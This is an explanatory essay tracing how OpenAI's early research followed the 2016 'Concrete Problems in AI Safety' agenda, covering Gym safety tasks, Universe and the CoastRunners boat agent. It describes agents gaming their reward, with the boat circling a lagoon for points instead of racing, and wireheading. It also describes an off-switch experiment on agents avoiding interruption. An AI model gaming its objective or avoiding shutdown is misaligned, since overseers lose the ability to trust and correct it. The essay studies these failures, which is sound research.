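# How OpenAI's Research From 2016 to 2019 Followed the "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" Agenda

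## The five accident problems of 2016 and OpenAI's part in naming them

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system, and picked out five problems they thought researchers could start experimenting on straight away: side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) still treats the list as the classic statement of the modern AI safety problem, and all five names appear among the test categories of *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a collection of safety tests for current AI models.

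OpenAI was about six months old when the paper came out. It was a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco whose founders, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, wanted to build AI with general abilities and spread its benefits widely. One of the six authors worked there, another did part of his work there, and the lead author joined within weeks. Over the next three years OpenAI built game environments, trained robots and published language models. Some of that work relates to the five problems much more directly than the rest. Judging how far the laboratory followed an agenda it had helped write requires comparing individual projects with the paper's specific proposals.

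### Agents, rewards and data

In machine learning, engineers choose an objective function, a formula that scores how well a program does, and an algorithm adjusts the program to raise the score. The engineers don't write out the rules of the program's behaviour themselves. In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, said the score might be the share of words a speech recognizer gets right, or the share of games won by a program that plays the board game Go.

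Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting. Engineers put the agent into an environment, such as a video game or a simulated room. At each step *t* the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number *r<sub>t</sub>*, its reward. The reward function is the rule that computes this number from what happens in the environment. At first the agent acts more or less at random. The algorithm then makes it favour whatever led to a higher total, *r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + …*, over an episode, which is one run of the game or task. If the designers want the agent to avoid breaking things, breakage has to affect the reward.

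An agent can't learn which actions bring reward without trying some that look bad. This is called exploration, and a common method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time.

Engineers also distinguish between the training data a system learns from and the test data they check it on. When both come from the same source, a good test score is weak evidence of how the system will do on data from somewhere else. Amodei had run into this in his earlier work on speech. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that a recognizer can learn from 10,000 hours of American speech, handle an American speaker perfectly, and then do terribly with a British or Indian accent. It bothered him that such failures are silent, and that engineers wouldn't accept silent, random failure in other safety-critical machinery.

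### Three places where a design can go wrong

Amodei and colleagues sorted the five problems by where in the design process the trouble starts. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. In other cases the objective is fine, but the system may still do harm because it has learned from too little data or the wrong data, or is still learning. They illustrate each case with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

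**Side effects** come from a wrong objective. Suppose the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and the quickest path goes through a vase. The robot knocks the vase over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A designer could add a penalty for breaking that vase, but nobody can list everything in an office that shouldn't be broken. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore suggests a general penalty on impact that would carry over from task to task, since a painting robot shouldn't knock over the furniture either.

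The obvious penalty is the distance *d(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>0</sub>)* between the room's present state, *s<sub>i</sub>*, and its starting state, *s<sub>0</sub>*, but a robot that tries to keep this distance small will also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. It works better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, though standing still is not always harmless (the robot might be halfway through carrying something heavy). "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a modest experiment in which an agent pursues a simple goal, such as moving a block, with vases scattered around it. Each episode has a new random obstacle course, and the experiment tests whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being explicitly told to. Later experiments would use real environments, and then tasks entirely new to the agent.

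**Reward hacking** also starts from a wrong objective, but here the robot collects the reward without doing the job. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can shut off its vision or cover the mess with something opaque. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. A measure can also work well until an agent optimizes it hard. The amount of bleach a robot uses may track how much cleaning it does, until the robot is rewarded for using bleach and pours it down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law. A capable enough agent might even tamper with the sensor or circuit that computes its reward, which researchers call wireheading.

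"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed ten partial defences against reward hacking and said a full solution would probably be very difficult. A ceiling on reward, for instance, rules out some extreme strategies but does not prevent a robot from closing its eyes. The paper proposed experiments based on the "delusion box" from earlier theoretical work, a device with which an agent distorts its own perceptions so that it appears to be getting high reward. The experiments would use environments where such devices arise naturally, such as a physics simulation in which an agent could alter the light reaching it. Researchers would then look for learning methods that produce agents that keep pursuing the external goal instead of distorting their perceptions.

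**Scalable oversight** is the problem of training a system when its objective takes too much time or effort to check. (The paper's abstract calls it "scalable supervision.") The robot should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. It could settle doubtful cases by asking people whether they have lost anything, but a robot that asked about every object would be no help. In training it therefore has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether it can see any dirt on the floor, and these don't always match what the owner wants. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that limited oversight worsens the previous two problems, side effects and reward hacking, because an owner who examined the office for several hours would probably notice both the broken vase and the hidden mess. Progress on oversight might therefore help with both, which gives a small laboratory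 a reason to start there.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed semi-supervised RL as its main framework for studying scalable oversight. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on all of them, so it needs some way to estimate the reward it can't see. One option was to train a model to predict the reward, and the paper cited earlier work that had done so with direct human feedback. The proposed experiments grew harder in stages. The first was a basic control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes, to test whether the agent could learn nearly as fast as if it saw the reward every time. Next came Atari games, with the agent choosing a few moments to ask about, such as the frames in which an enemy ship blows up. The last was a task with a much more complex reward, perhaps robot locomotion, where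 a person could supply the rewards directly.

**Safe exploration** means keeping an agent from doing harm while it learns. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers often prevent such harm by hard-coding safe behavior. For example, a robot helicopter can have an override that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, but an agent running a power grid does not meet those conditions.

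Amodei and colleagues considered safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems. They mentioned existing methods that keep a safety function separate from the performance function and try to satisfy constraints on the safety function with high probability. They thought the field lacked a good common test, so they proposed a broad suite of toy environments with conceptually distinct pitfalls, both physical and abstract. They wanted the catastrophes to have enough pattern for a clever agent to predict them, and enough variety that an agent couldn't simply memorize them. The eventual goal was a single system that avoids catastrophe in every environment in the suite.

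**Distributional shift** is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen one before. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls the training distribution *p<sub>0</sub>* and the distribution in use *p\**. It says that a system should often perform well on *p\** and should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

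The suggested experiment focuses on the second requirement. Researchers would train a leading speech recognizer on a standard dataset, then test it on noisy and accented speech. Its results would have to be well calibrated, though not necessarily good. A well-calibrated system is right about 70% of the time on words it is 70% sure of. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses training on many different distributions in the hope that the system would cope with a new one. Amodei's speech work had given some encouragement for that, but the paper adds that the system would still need to detect when it could not cope.

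### Accidents outside the laboratory

All of this places the fault in the system or in how its designer specified and trained it. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object that most accidents in the field don't fit this description. They matched three of the five problems with real cases. For safe exploration, they used, among others, the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, but US crash investigators attributed the accident to the company's "inadequate safety culture," in which managers could review their safety drivers' behavior but rarely did. For scalable oversight, they chose IBM's Watson cancer adviser, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journal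 articles, and the project ended before any physician trusted it with actual patients. Raji and Dobbe argue that a taxonomy limited to the developer's technical choices will miss the operators, managers and bystanders whose actions determine the outcome.

Some of this is a disagreement about scope. Amodei and colleagues named privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy as neighbouring topics, endorsed work on them, and deliberately left them out. The Uber crash is also a loose fit for safe exploration, since the car was not trying risky actions in order to learn from them. OpenAI launched its first commercial product only in 2020 (OpenAI, 2020), so from 2016 to 2019 it had no paying customers whose use of its systems it could have studied. Still, the objection points to a gap in the definition, because an accident in the 2016 sense presupposes a designer who meant well. Raji and Dobbe mention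 Netflix, which was sued over the exposure of subscribers' private records in a contest to improve its recommendations. Where a company foresees a harm to others and accepts it, calling that harm a "side effect" understates the company's responsibility.

### The authors and OpenAI's announcement

Three of the six authors, Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, were at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. Amodei and Olah contributed equally. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford. Only John Schulman gave OpenAI as his affiliation. Paul Christiano gave Berkeley, where he was a PhD student, but according to the acknowledgements he did a minority of his work as a contractor, for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. In *Team update*, Brockman had welcomed him to OpenAI as someone who had written extensively about AI safety.

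OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), published on 21 June by Christiano and Greg Brockman, the laboratory's chief technology officer, credited the agenda to a paper "led by Google Brain researchers" with co-authors at OpenAI. Christiano and Brockman restated the five problems with their own examples, such as an agent that learns to navigate without ever falling off a ledge. They called the problems very practical and reported that some were already making their way into OpenAI Gym, the laboratory's toolkit of RL environments. They hoped the list would inspire more people to work on safety, "whether at OpenAI or elsewhere", but did not commit OpenAI to any particular project. Olah's announcement for Google a day later, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), was no more specific about plans. It described the five as long-term research questions that were minor issues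 at the time but important for future systems.

Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone. Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended it as a guide to the research that his foundation, the Open Philanthropy Project, would be most excited to fund. He also disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of the foundation.

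Much of the paper's purpose was to win people over. Amodei and Olah later helped to found the AI company Anthropic, which published a conversation among its co-founders in December 2024. In it, one of the paper's authors remembered the paper as "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously at the time. The plan was to collect problems that people would agree were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He had talked to some 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He thought the paper was important for building consensus, but said that its list had not held up so well and that he now considered these "not really the right problems".

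That is hindsight from eight years later, and it can't show what anyone at OpenAI believed in 2016. But if the authors chose the five problems partly because their colleagues would find them respectable, OpenAI's name on the paper is poor evidence that the laboratory meant to work through all five.

Amodei indicated the intent more clearly after he joined OpenAI in July 2016. OpenAI's *Team update August* introduced him as a main co-author of the paper. In the interview that Conn published at the end of that August, he called the paper an agenda and said that he and his co-authors meant to follow it with papers that tackled the problems in real systems. He said that this was part of his work at OpenAI and that the collaboration with Google would continue. Christiano came to OpenAI from Berkeley. OpenAI's *Team update*, from when the staff had reached 45, lists him among former interns who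 had joined full-time, and according to the OpenAI Foundation he led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021.

In July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that the safety team was himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. OpenAI had about 55 people at the time. He put the number of people doing technical safety work of any kind at three or four. He said most of his colleagues thought the issues were worth thinking about, but many doubted that anyone could do useful safety work yet. A team that small could not have run five research programmes at once, whatever its members thought of the five problems.

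### When OpenAI can be said to have pursued a problem

Amodei's research philosophy makes it harder to tell from the record which projects were safety work. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) summarizes his view that the research most valuable for safety also helps with current problems and can be done in the same way as any other machine learning research. If he was right, a safety project and an ordinary project may look identical to an outsider. He told Wiblin that even some colleagues who were shown the team's work recognized it as machine learning but could not see how it connected to the more powerful systems that worried him.

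For any project, it helps to ask whether the researchers said at the time that they were addressing one of the five problems, whether the safety staff did the work, and whether the researchers measured what Amodei and colleagues had asked for in 2016.

Stated aims are the weakest evidence of the three, because they are easy to state and easy to drop. Amodei was excited about Universe, OpenAI's platform for training agents on browser and computer games, as a test bed for safety, but OpenAI was de-emphasizing it within a year of his arrival. Staffing is stronger evidence, because OpenAI had few safety researchers and each project must have taken up much of their year. It isn't conclusive, since Amodei also did work that was not strictly about safety in order to keep up with the field. Measurement is the strictest of the three. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined robustness to distributional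 shift as both performing well in new conditions and recognizing when performance is poor. A study that trains an agent on some game levels and reports its score on new ones tests only the first. Such a study may still teach a good deal about the problem, but if it never mentioned safety and no one from the safety team took part, it is little evidence that OpenAI was following the agenda.

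## Gym and Universe as planned testbeds for the accident problems

Experiments on the five problems needed environments, and OpenAI was already building them. In April 2016, two months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, it released Gym, a toolkit that gives many RL tasks a common interface, so that a researcher can run an algorithm on both a balancing exercise and an Atari game without rewriting it. In December 2016 OpenAI added Universe, which did the same for a thousand games and browser tasks. OpenAI's first attempts to study accidents used these two platforms.

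### Safety tasks in Gym

When OpenAI announced the paper, it mentioned that some of the paper's problems were being added to Gym but did not name the tasks or the people writing them. Amodei had not yet joined OpenAI, so this work predates the safety team that consisted of him and Christiano. The tasks are slightly modified versions of two standard exercises. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. In Pendulum, the agent tries to swing a hanging rod up and hold it there.

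Three of the tasks closely follow a proposal in the paper. *RL Agents*, a web page listing 777 Gym tasks, gives their names as SemisuperPendulumRandom, SemisuperPendulumNoise and SemisuperPendulumDecay. "Semisuper" stands for semi-supervised RL, the framework that Amodei and colleagues had proposed for scalable oversight. They had suggested trying it first on two control exercises, one of which was pendulum swing-up. Judging by the names, the agent sees the reward only at random in the first version, with noise added in the second, and less and less often in the third. Amodei and colleagues had proposed only the random version.

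Two other tasks, PredictActionsCartpole and PredictObsCartpole, require the agent to submit five predictions along with its push at each step. It predicts five further pushes, left or right, in the first task and five sets of the four numbers that describe the cart and pole in the second. An agent that can announce what it is about to do gives a person time to step in and prevent an accident. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not propose such an experiment. Its closest idea, in the discussion of side effects, is that designers might encourage agents to act so that an observer can easily infer their goals.

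OffSwitchCartpole is about shutdown, which Amodei and colleagues had mentioned only in a parenthesis, calling it an interesting problem in its own right. According to *Outdated*, Möhn's notebook of experiments from early 2017, the environment has the same physics as CartPole but interrupts the agent whenever the cart moves more than 1.0 units to the right of centre. An agent that keeps losing reward this way has a reason to stay on the left. The same tendency could lead a more capable system to avoid its off switch.

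Möhn, who used Gym from outside OpenAI, wanted to know whether this happens in practice. Theorists had shown that Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, is safe to interrupt under certain conditions, such as visiting every state infinitely often, which no real training run can meet. He trained Q-learning and a related algorithm, Sarsa(λ), with and without the interruptions, and counted how long the cart spent on each side of the centre. At first he concluded that interruptions pushed both algorithms well to the left, but after some corrections he withdrew the conclusion and marked the notebook as outdated. The agents tended to favour one side even without interruptions, the favoured side changed from run to run, and in several runs the interrupted agents ended up further to the right. Even in a task this simple, an experimenter needs a careful measure of what counts as avoiding interruption,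 which the task did not provide.

Of the five problems, only scalable oversight got Gym tasks modelled on proposals in "Concrete Problems". Nobody added the paper's room full of vases or its delusion box. In November 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a paper from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, credited Gym with spurring RL research but said that no comprehensive set of environments for AI safety problems existed yet. DeepMind had an interest in saying this because it was introducing its own set, but Gym's safety tasks were a handful of variations on two beginners' exercises and hardly amounted to a comprehensive set.

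### How Universe worked

Universe was far more ambitious than Gym. OpenAI's *Universe* (5 December 2016) described an agent that would use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Each game or website ran inside a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The container shared its screen through VNC, a protocol for controlling one computer from another. The agent received the screen image as an array of pixels, up to 60 times a second, and sent back key presses and mouse movements. A separate connection carried the reward.

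Because the agent needed only the screen and the keys, OpenAI could add a program without its source code or access to its internals. The staff sifted through more than 30,000 Flash games, small games then played in web browsers, and estimated that about ten times as many existed. The first release included 1,000 of them, along with 80 miniature browser tasks that ranged from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. OpenAI had also begun work on harder browser tasks, such as searching for a flight on a recorded copy of a booking site.

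Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games came with a reward function. Earlier platforms could read an Atari game's score directly from its memory, but Flash games store their scores in too many ways for this to work. OpenAI therefore built a neural network to read the score off the screen and used that score as the reward.

This design left openings for reward hacking. An agent might raise a game's score without playing well, or learn to exploit the mistakes of the neural network that read the score. Amodei and colleagues had imagined an Atari agent that could alter the displayed score without altering the real one, and in Universe the displayed score was the reward. OpenAI did not discuss this weakness in the announcement, but it let researchers look for reward hacking in games that nobody had designed to produce it.

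OpenAI did not mention safety in the announcement. Its stated goal was a single agent that could use past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly, which it called a major step towards general intelligence. Jack Clark, who worked on communications for the project, gave a strategic reason for the effort in his newsletter, *Import AI*. He saw the time OpenAI had spent on Universe as a sign that competition in AI was shifting from fixed datasets to environments and computing power (Clark, 2016).

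Still, an agent in an unfamiliar environment faces distributional shift. Scientific American (2016) quoted the researcher José Hernández-Orallo as saying that a neural network of the time could learn to navigate a 3D maze fairly quickly, but was "completely lost" if someone changed the maze's colour. Researchers who wanted more capable agents and those who worried about accidents would both want to study that failure, and could do so on the same platform. Amodei helped build the platform, and OpenAI credited him with work on the initial agents and on baseline algorithms for others to compare theirs against.

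### The January 2017 talk

A month after the release, Amodei presented the case for using Universe in safety work. His slides, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017), dated 4 January, open with the five problems from the paper. They then show a video of Universe, followed by demonstrations for three of the problems. Reward hacking has a video and a link to a blog post by Amodei and Clark about an agent in a boat-racing game. Safe exploration has one video, made with help from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on Universe's browser tasks. Distributional shift has two videos. Side effects and scalable oversight appear only in the opening list.

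Amodei later explained the shift experiment to Wiblin. With a hundred Flash racing games on the platform, a researcher could train an agent on one until it drove well, then put it in another and watch how it went wrong. Universe made the switch easy because every game used the same screen and keyboard, so nobody had to rebuild the agent. The games would also differ in ways that no experimenter had chosen, since many developers had made them. In the paper's notation, the first game supplies the training distribution *p<sub>0</sub>* and the second supplies *p\**.

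As Amodei described it, the experiment would show what an agent's mistakes look like after the change. He did not mention measuring the agent's confidence, which had been the main point of the paper's own experiment with speech recognizers.

For safe exploration, a thousand games by unrelated developers would supply much of the variety of pitfalls that Amodei and colleagues had wanted in a test suite. Amodei also told Wiblin that he hoped to study open-world problems, in which an agent has a very large space to explore and many possible actions. But the paper had noted that exploring in a video game does limited harm, since at worst the agent loses some points or takes some damage. So a researcher would have had to decide which game events to treat as catastrophes and count them separately from the score.

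Amodei gave no reason on the slides for leaving out the other two problems. Side effects may have been a poor match for arcade games, which usually contain little outside the score that anyone would want to protect. The omission of scalable oversight is more surprising, because 900 of the Flash games had no reward function. A person could have supplied judgments for an agent to learn from, much as the paper had suggested for its most advanced experiment. OpenAI proposed other uses for those games, such as recording people as they played, and the safety team later studied human feedback in other environments.

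Only one of the three demonstrations, the boat race, seems to have led to a published account, which was a blog post. The safe exploration and distributional shift work appears to have gone no further than the videos. The slides give no scores, methods or comparisons between algorithms for either, so other researchers had nothing to reproduce. These two demonstrations contribute very little as research, but they are good evidence of what Amodei intended in January 2017, because he had spent time making them and had enlisted a colleague from outside the safety team.

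### Why OpenAI moved away from Universe

By July 2017, when Amodei spoke to Wiblin, OpenAI was putting less emphasis on Universe. He called it "a little bit ahead of its time" and blamed its asynchronous design. Because Universe connected to games through a remote desktop, the workers (copies of the program that gathered experience in parallel) had to run out of step with one another. This was very hard to combine with machine learning, for reasons the team worked out only later. Amodei called those reasons complicated and did not explain them.

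In an ordinary Gym task, the game pauses while the agent computes, but a Universe game kept running. When the agent and the game were in different places and connected over the public internet, OpenAI measured average delays of 110 milliseconds for the picture to arrive, 10 for the agent to choose an action and 30 for the action to take effect. The total of 150 milliseconds is shorter than a typical human reaction time of about 250. But the delays fluctuated, so the same key press in the same situation could have different results, and the algorithm had to learn from these inconsistent outcomes.

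OpenAI knew about the lag from the start and had tested whether agents could learn despite it. It chose Pong, one of the easiest Atari games, and ran it at four times normal speed. After an hour of training, its starter agent scored +17 out of a possible 21, while human players scored −11 at that speed. Agents also learned several of the racing games after some standard adjustments. Asynchrony therefore didn't prevent learning, but it made results harder to interpret, which is a serious problem for an experiment on distributional shift. If an agent drives well in one game and crashes in the next, the cause may be the unfamiliar road or just a longer delay in the second game.

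In the December announcement, OpenAI had promised that within weeks it would have a benchmark for transfer learning, in which an agent uses what it learned on one task to do better at another. By July, Amodei was instead describing a replacement for the platform. He said it would keep "basically the same idea", a large and varied collection of environments, but would run synchronously so that researchers could compare algorithms and measure progress properly. Gym Retro, OpenAI's later collection of console games, fits that description.

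The change preserved the plan to train agents on some games and test them on others. Amodei told Wiblin that he had done some transfer learning work and that it was "a little bit safety motivated", because environments broad enough for transfer are also broad enough to show distributional shift. However, console games could not replace websites and ordinary software, where an agent can do many more kinds of things and some of its mistakes would have real consequences. Safe exploration was left without a testbed until November 2019, when OpenAI released a dedicated set of environments for it with *Safety Gym* (2019).

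Meanwhile, DeepMind (2017) published a much simpler experiment on distributional shift. The researchers trained agents to avoid a patch of lava on a small grid, then moved the lava, and one agent ran straight into it. The grid had none of the variety that attracted Amodei to Universe, but the researchers knew exactly what had changed between training and test, and they released the environment so that anyone could repeat the result.

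## The boat-racing agent and its use to explain reward hacking

The boat race is the demonstration that outsiders remember from Amodei's work with Universe. He and Clark published it on 21 December 2016, sixteen days after OpenAI released the platform, in a short OpenAI blog post with a video, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*.

### A high score without finishing the race

CoastRunners is a browser game in which the player steers a motorboat along a course against other boats. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress. OpenAI assumed that a boat with a high score would also race well, so it added the game to an internal benchmark for RL systems on racing games and trained an agent on the score.

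The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets. Targets in the game reappear some time after a boat knocks them over, and the agent learned to turn in a large circle, timed to hit all three just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20% higher, on average, than human players.

OpenAI's assumption probably holds for people. Someone trying to win passes many of the targets on the way, so human players with high scores should also race well. But nothing in the agent's training favoured finishing, and once the agent found a better way to score, a high score no longer meant a good race. The bleach example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" works the same way.

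The 20% figure is the only result OpenAI reported. Clark and Amodei did not name the algorithm or give the number of training runs, the number of human players or any actual scores. They also did not train a second agent on a corrected reward for comparison. The post is good evidence that this failure can occur in an ordinary game that nobody built to produce it, but not of how often that happens.

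### When looping pays more than racing

A boat that circles the lagoon can score more points than one that finishes the race. In an example with invented numbers, each target is worth 100 points and a run lasts 120 seconds. A boat that races hits 40 targets, crosses the line and earns 4,000 points. A boat in the lagoon hits three targets on each 7.5-second circuit, so it completes 16 circuits and earns 16 × 300 = 4,800 points, which is 20% more.

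In general, let *T* be the length of the run, *c* the time one loop takes, *k* the number of targets in the loop and *N* the number of targets a racing boat hits. Looping scores higher than racing when *kT/c* > *N*. Here *kT/c* is 3 × 120 / 7.5 = 48, which is more than 40. The value of a target cancels out, so halving the value of every target would not change which strategy scores higher.

If the targets reappeared a little more slowly, so that a circuit took 10 seconds, the looping boat would complete 12 circuits and earn 3,600 points. Racing would then be the better strategy, and a designer watching the trained agent would see it race properly and have no reason to doubt the reward.

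Amodei drew this lesson himself when he described the boat to Wiblin, saying that a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour. He said the relation between the two is so opaque that a person can look at a reward function, think they know what it means, and be wrong. He also said that in one sense nobody should be surprised, because circling is the correct solution to the problem the agent had. OpenAI reported training on only one reward function, so the post doesn't demonstrate the point about small changes, but the arithmetic makes it easy to believe.

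A fixed bonus for finishing works only if the run is short enough. With 1,000 extra points, the racing boat earns 5,000 and beats the loop. If the run lasts 240 seconds, however, looping earns 9,600 and the bonus is far too small. With no time limit, no fixed bonus is enough. A more reliable fix is to reward forward progress and deduct the same amount for going back, so that a boat that circles back to its starting point gains nothing. Such rewards are called potential-based. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) used the boat in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post, to explain that rewards for intermediate steps can change which strategy is best unless they are potential-based.

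DeepMind had already turned the problem into a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which includes a miniature boat race on a ring of eight tiles, four of them marked with arrows. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which still uses the task, gives the rules: the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. A full lap takes eight steps and earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off a single arrow tile takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. Both strategies earn half a point per step, so an agent trained on the visible reward has no reason to prefer the lap. The back-and-forth strategy scores zero on a hidden measure of net progress around the track. An agent trained only on the visible reward finds this exploit on its own.

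### The three proposed remedies

Clark and Amodei recommended careful reward design and also named three lines of research that OpenAI was exploring. One was learning from demonstrations, in which an agent imitates people and needs no reward function. Since nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to complete the course, the agent would do so too.

Another approach was human feedback, in which a person rates the agent's episodes or shares control with it. The researchers thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped this agent from going in circles. That is plausible, because anyone who watches the video can tell that the boat isn't racing.

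The last idea was to train an agent on many similar games so that it could infer a "common sense" reward function for a new one. The goal in most racing games is to reach the finish, so the inferred reward might favour finishing regardless of how CoastRunners itself awarded points. Clark and Amodei thought this was closer to how a person approaches an unfamiliar game.

They acknowledged that inferring a reward from other games could fail. An agent might learn from many racing games that driving off the road carries only a small penalty, then apply that lesson in a setting where leaving the road is much more serious. If a neural network infers the reward, it may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause large errors. The network could then assign a very high reward to behaviour that serves no sensible goal, and an agent maximizing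 that reward could exploit the error.

OpenAI did not report trying any of the three approaches on the boat. Inferring the reward required a platform like Universe, which OpenAI was de-emphasizing by the following summer. OpenAI developed human feedback the furthest, beginning with the safety team's work on reward models in 2017. Both feedback and demonstrations replace the game score with human judgment, so OpenAI was already treating reward hacking partly as a problem of oversight.

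The post omits some of the defences in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei and colleagues had suggested, for instance, making the reward function an agent that searches for behaviour the trained system rates highly but a person would rate poorly. They had also suggested trip wires, which are weaknesses that engineers deliberately plant and monitor to detect when a system starts to cheat.

### The boat as an argument

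Amodei told Wiblin that machine learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about machines malevolently rising up against their creators. Those who knew better worried that talking about safety would feed such fears. The boat example suited this audience because it involved a standard kind of agent, a game anyone could play and no malice.

The boat example also fit a broader argument Amodei was making at the time. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, he thought research had concentrated on making systems predict and act well and had neglected how to specify complex goals, and that a growing gap between the two could become dangerous. The boat agent steered with precise timing towards the wrong goal. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he printed in his newsletter, Clark (2025) recalled that when Amodei found the behaviour, he said "I love this boat"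 and that it explained the safety problem.

Writers, teachers and researchers have all reused the example. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* describes it early on, alongside cases that hurt people, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, introduces it as a comical example. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses DeepMind's miniature version as a task for modern language models. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, lists the boat as *Incident 65* and names OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and the injured party. An automatic classifier labelled the incident "post-deployment", although OpenAI had only been training the agent for an internal benchmark.

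Later accounts got some details wrong. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), written to accompany a textbook on value alignment, calls CoastRunners an Atari game. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, the kind a designer adds to guide an agent towards a goal, but they were the game's own score. Clark himself misremembered the loop in a speech nine years later, saying that the agent ran over one high-score barrel and set itself on fire so that it could hit the barrel again. In the post, the fires were a harmful side effect of circling and earned the agent nothing, so his version makes the agent seem more single-minded than the evidence supports.

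### Whether it shows more than a badly chosen score

A sceptic can say that OpenAI simply rewarded the wrong thing. On this view, someone should have checked how CoastRunners awards points before putting it in a racing benchmark, and any competent engineer who saw the video would reward progress instead. The mistake wasn't new either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes a textbook warning that an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them without achieving the real goal. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, Wiblin and Harris (2021) summarize an earlier case that Christian found while researching his book, in which an agent on a simulated bicycle did better by riding in circles than by reaching its destination.

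Amodei and colleagues had anticipated this objection six months before the post. They acknowledged that one could put bad objective functions down to the incompetence of individual designers, each case with its own remedy. They thought it more fruitful to look for general causes, and they listed six. Two of them were Goodhart's law and wireheading. The other four were:

- The agent sees only part of what the designer cares about.
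- A complicated system has more bugs for an agent to exploit.
- The reward depends on an abstract concept that a neural network has to learn, and the network can be wrong.
- The reward feeds on itself, as when a website prints popular advertisements in larger type and so makes them more popular.

The boat-racing agent is a clear example of Goodhart's law. It can't show that the other five causes of reward hacking listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" matter, or that they will get worse as systems improve.

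The sceptic is mostly right about the boat itself. The failure was harmless and easy to spot, and a better reward would probably have fixed it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that developers could often correct such problems in the simple systems of the time without much harm. But the repair would have taken some work. Amodei told Wiblin that the scoring was part of the game's program and could not be changed. OpenAI could have written its own reward, but Universe gave it access only to the screen, and OpenAI was working with a thousand Flash games. Researchers at a leading laboratory made a mistake that textbooks warn about, which suggests that incompetence doesn't fully explain the failure.

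Later work supports the general claim better than the boat example does. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by 2020. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) mentions three Atari games, Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, in which agents repeated a loop that gave a small reward each time. Its own experiments gave agents deliberately imperfect rewards in nine settings, and reward hacking appeared in five of them, according to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022).

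Skalse and colleagues open with the boat-racing example and then ask when an imperfect reward is safe to optimize. Here *R<sub>1</sub>* is the true reward and *R<sub>2</sub>* is the imperfect one, called the proxy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *J<sub>1</sub>(π)* and *J<sub>2</sub>(π)* are the expected total rewards from following policy *π* under *R<sub>1</sub>* and *R<sub>2</sub>*. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies *π* and *π′* such that *J<sub>1</sub>(π)* < *J<sub>1</sub>(π′)* but *J<sub>2</sub>(π)* > *J<sub>2</sub>(π′)*. In CoastRunners, *π* is looping and *π′* is racing.

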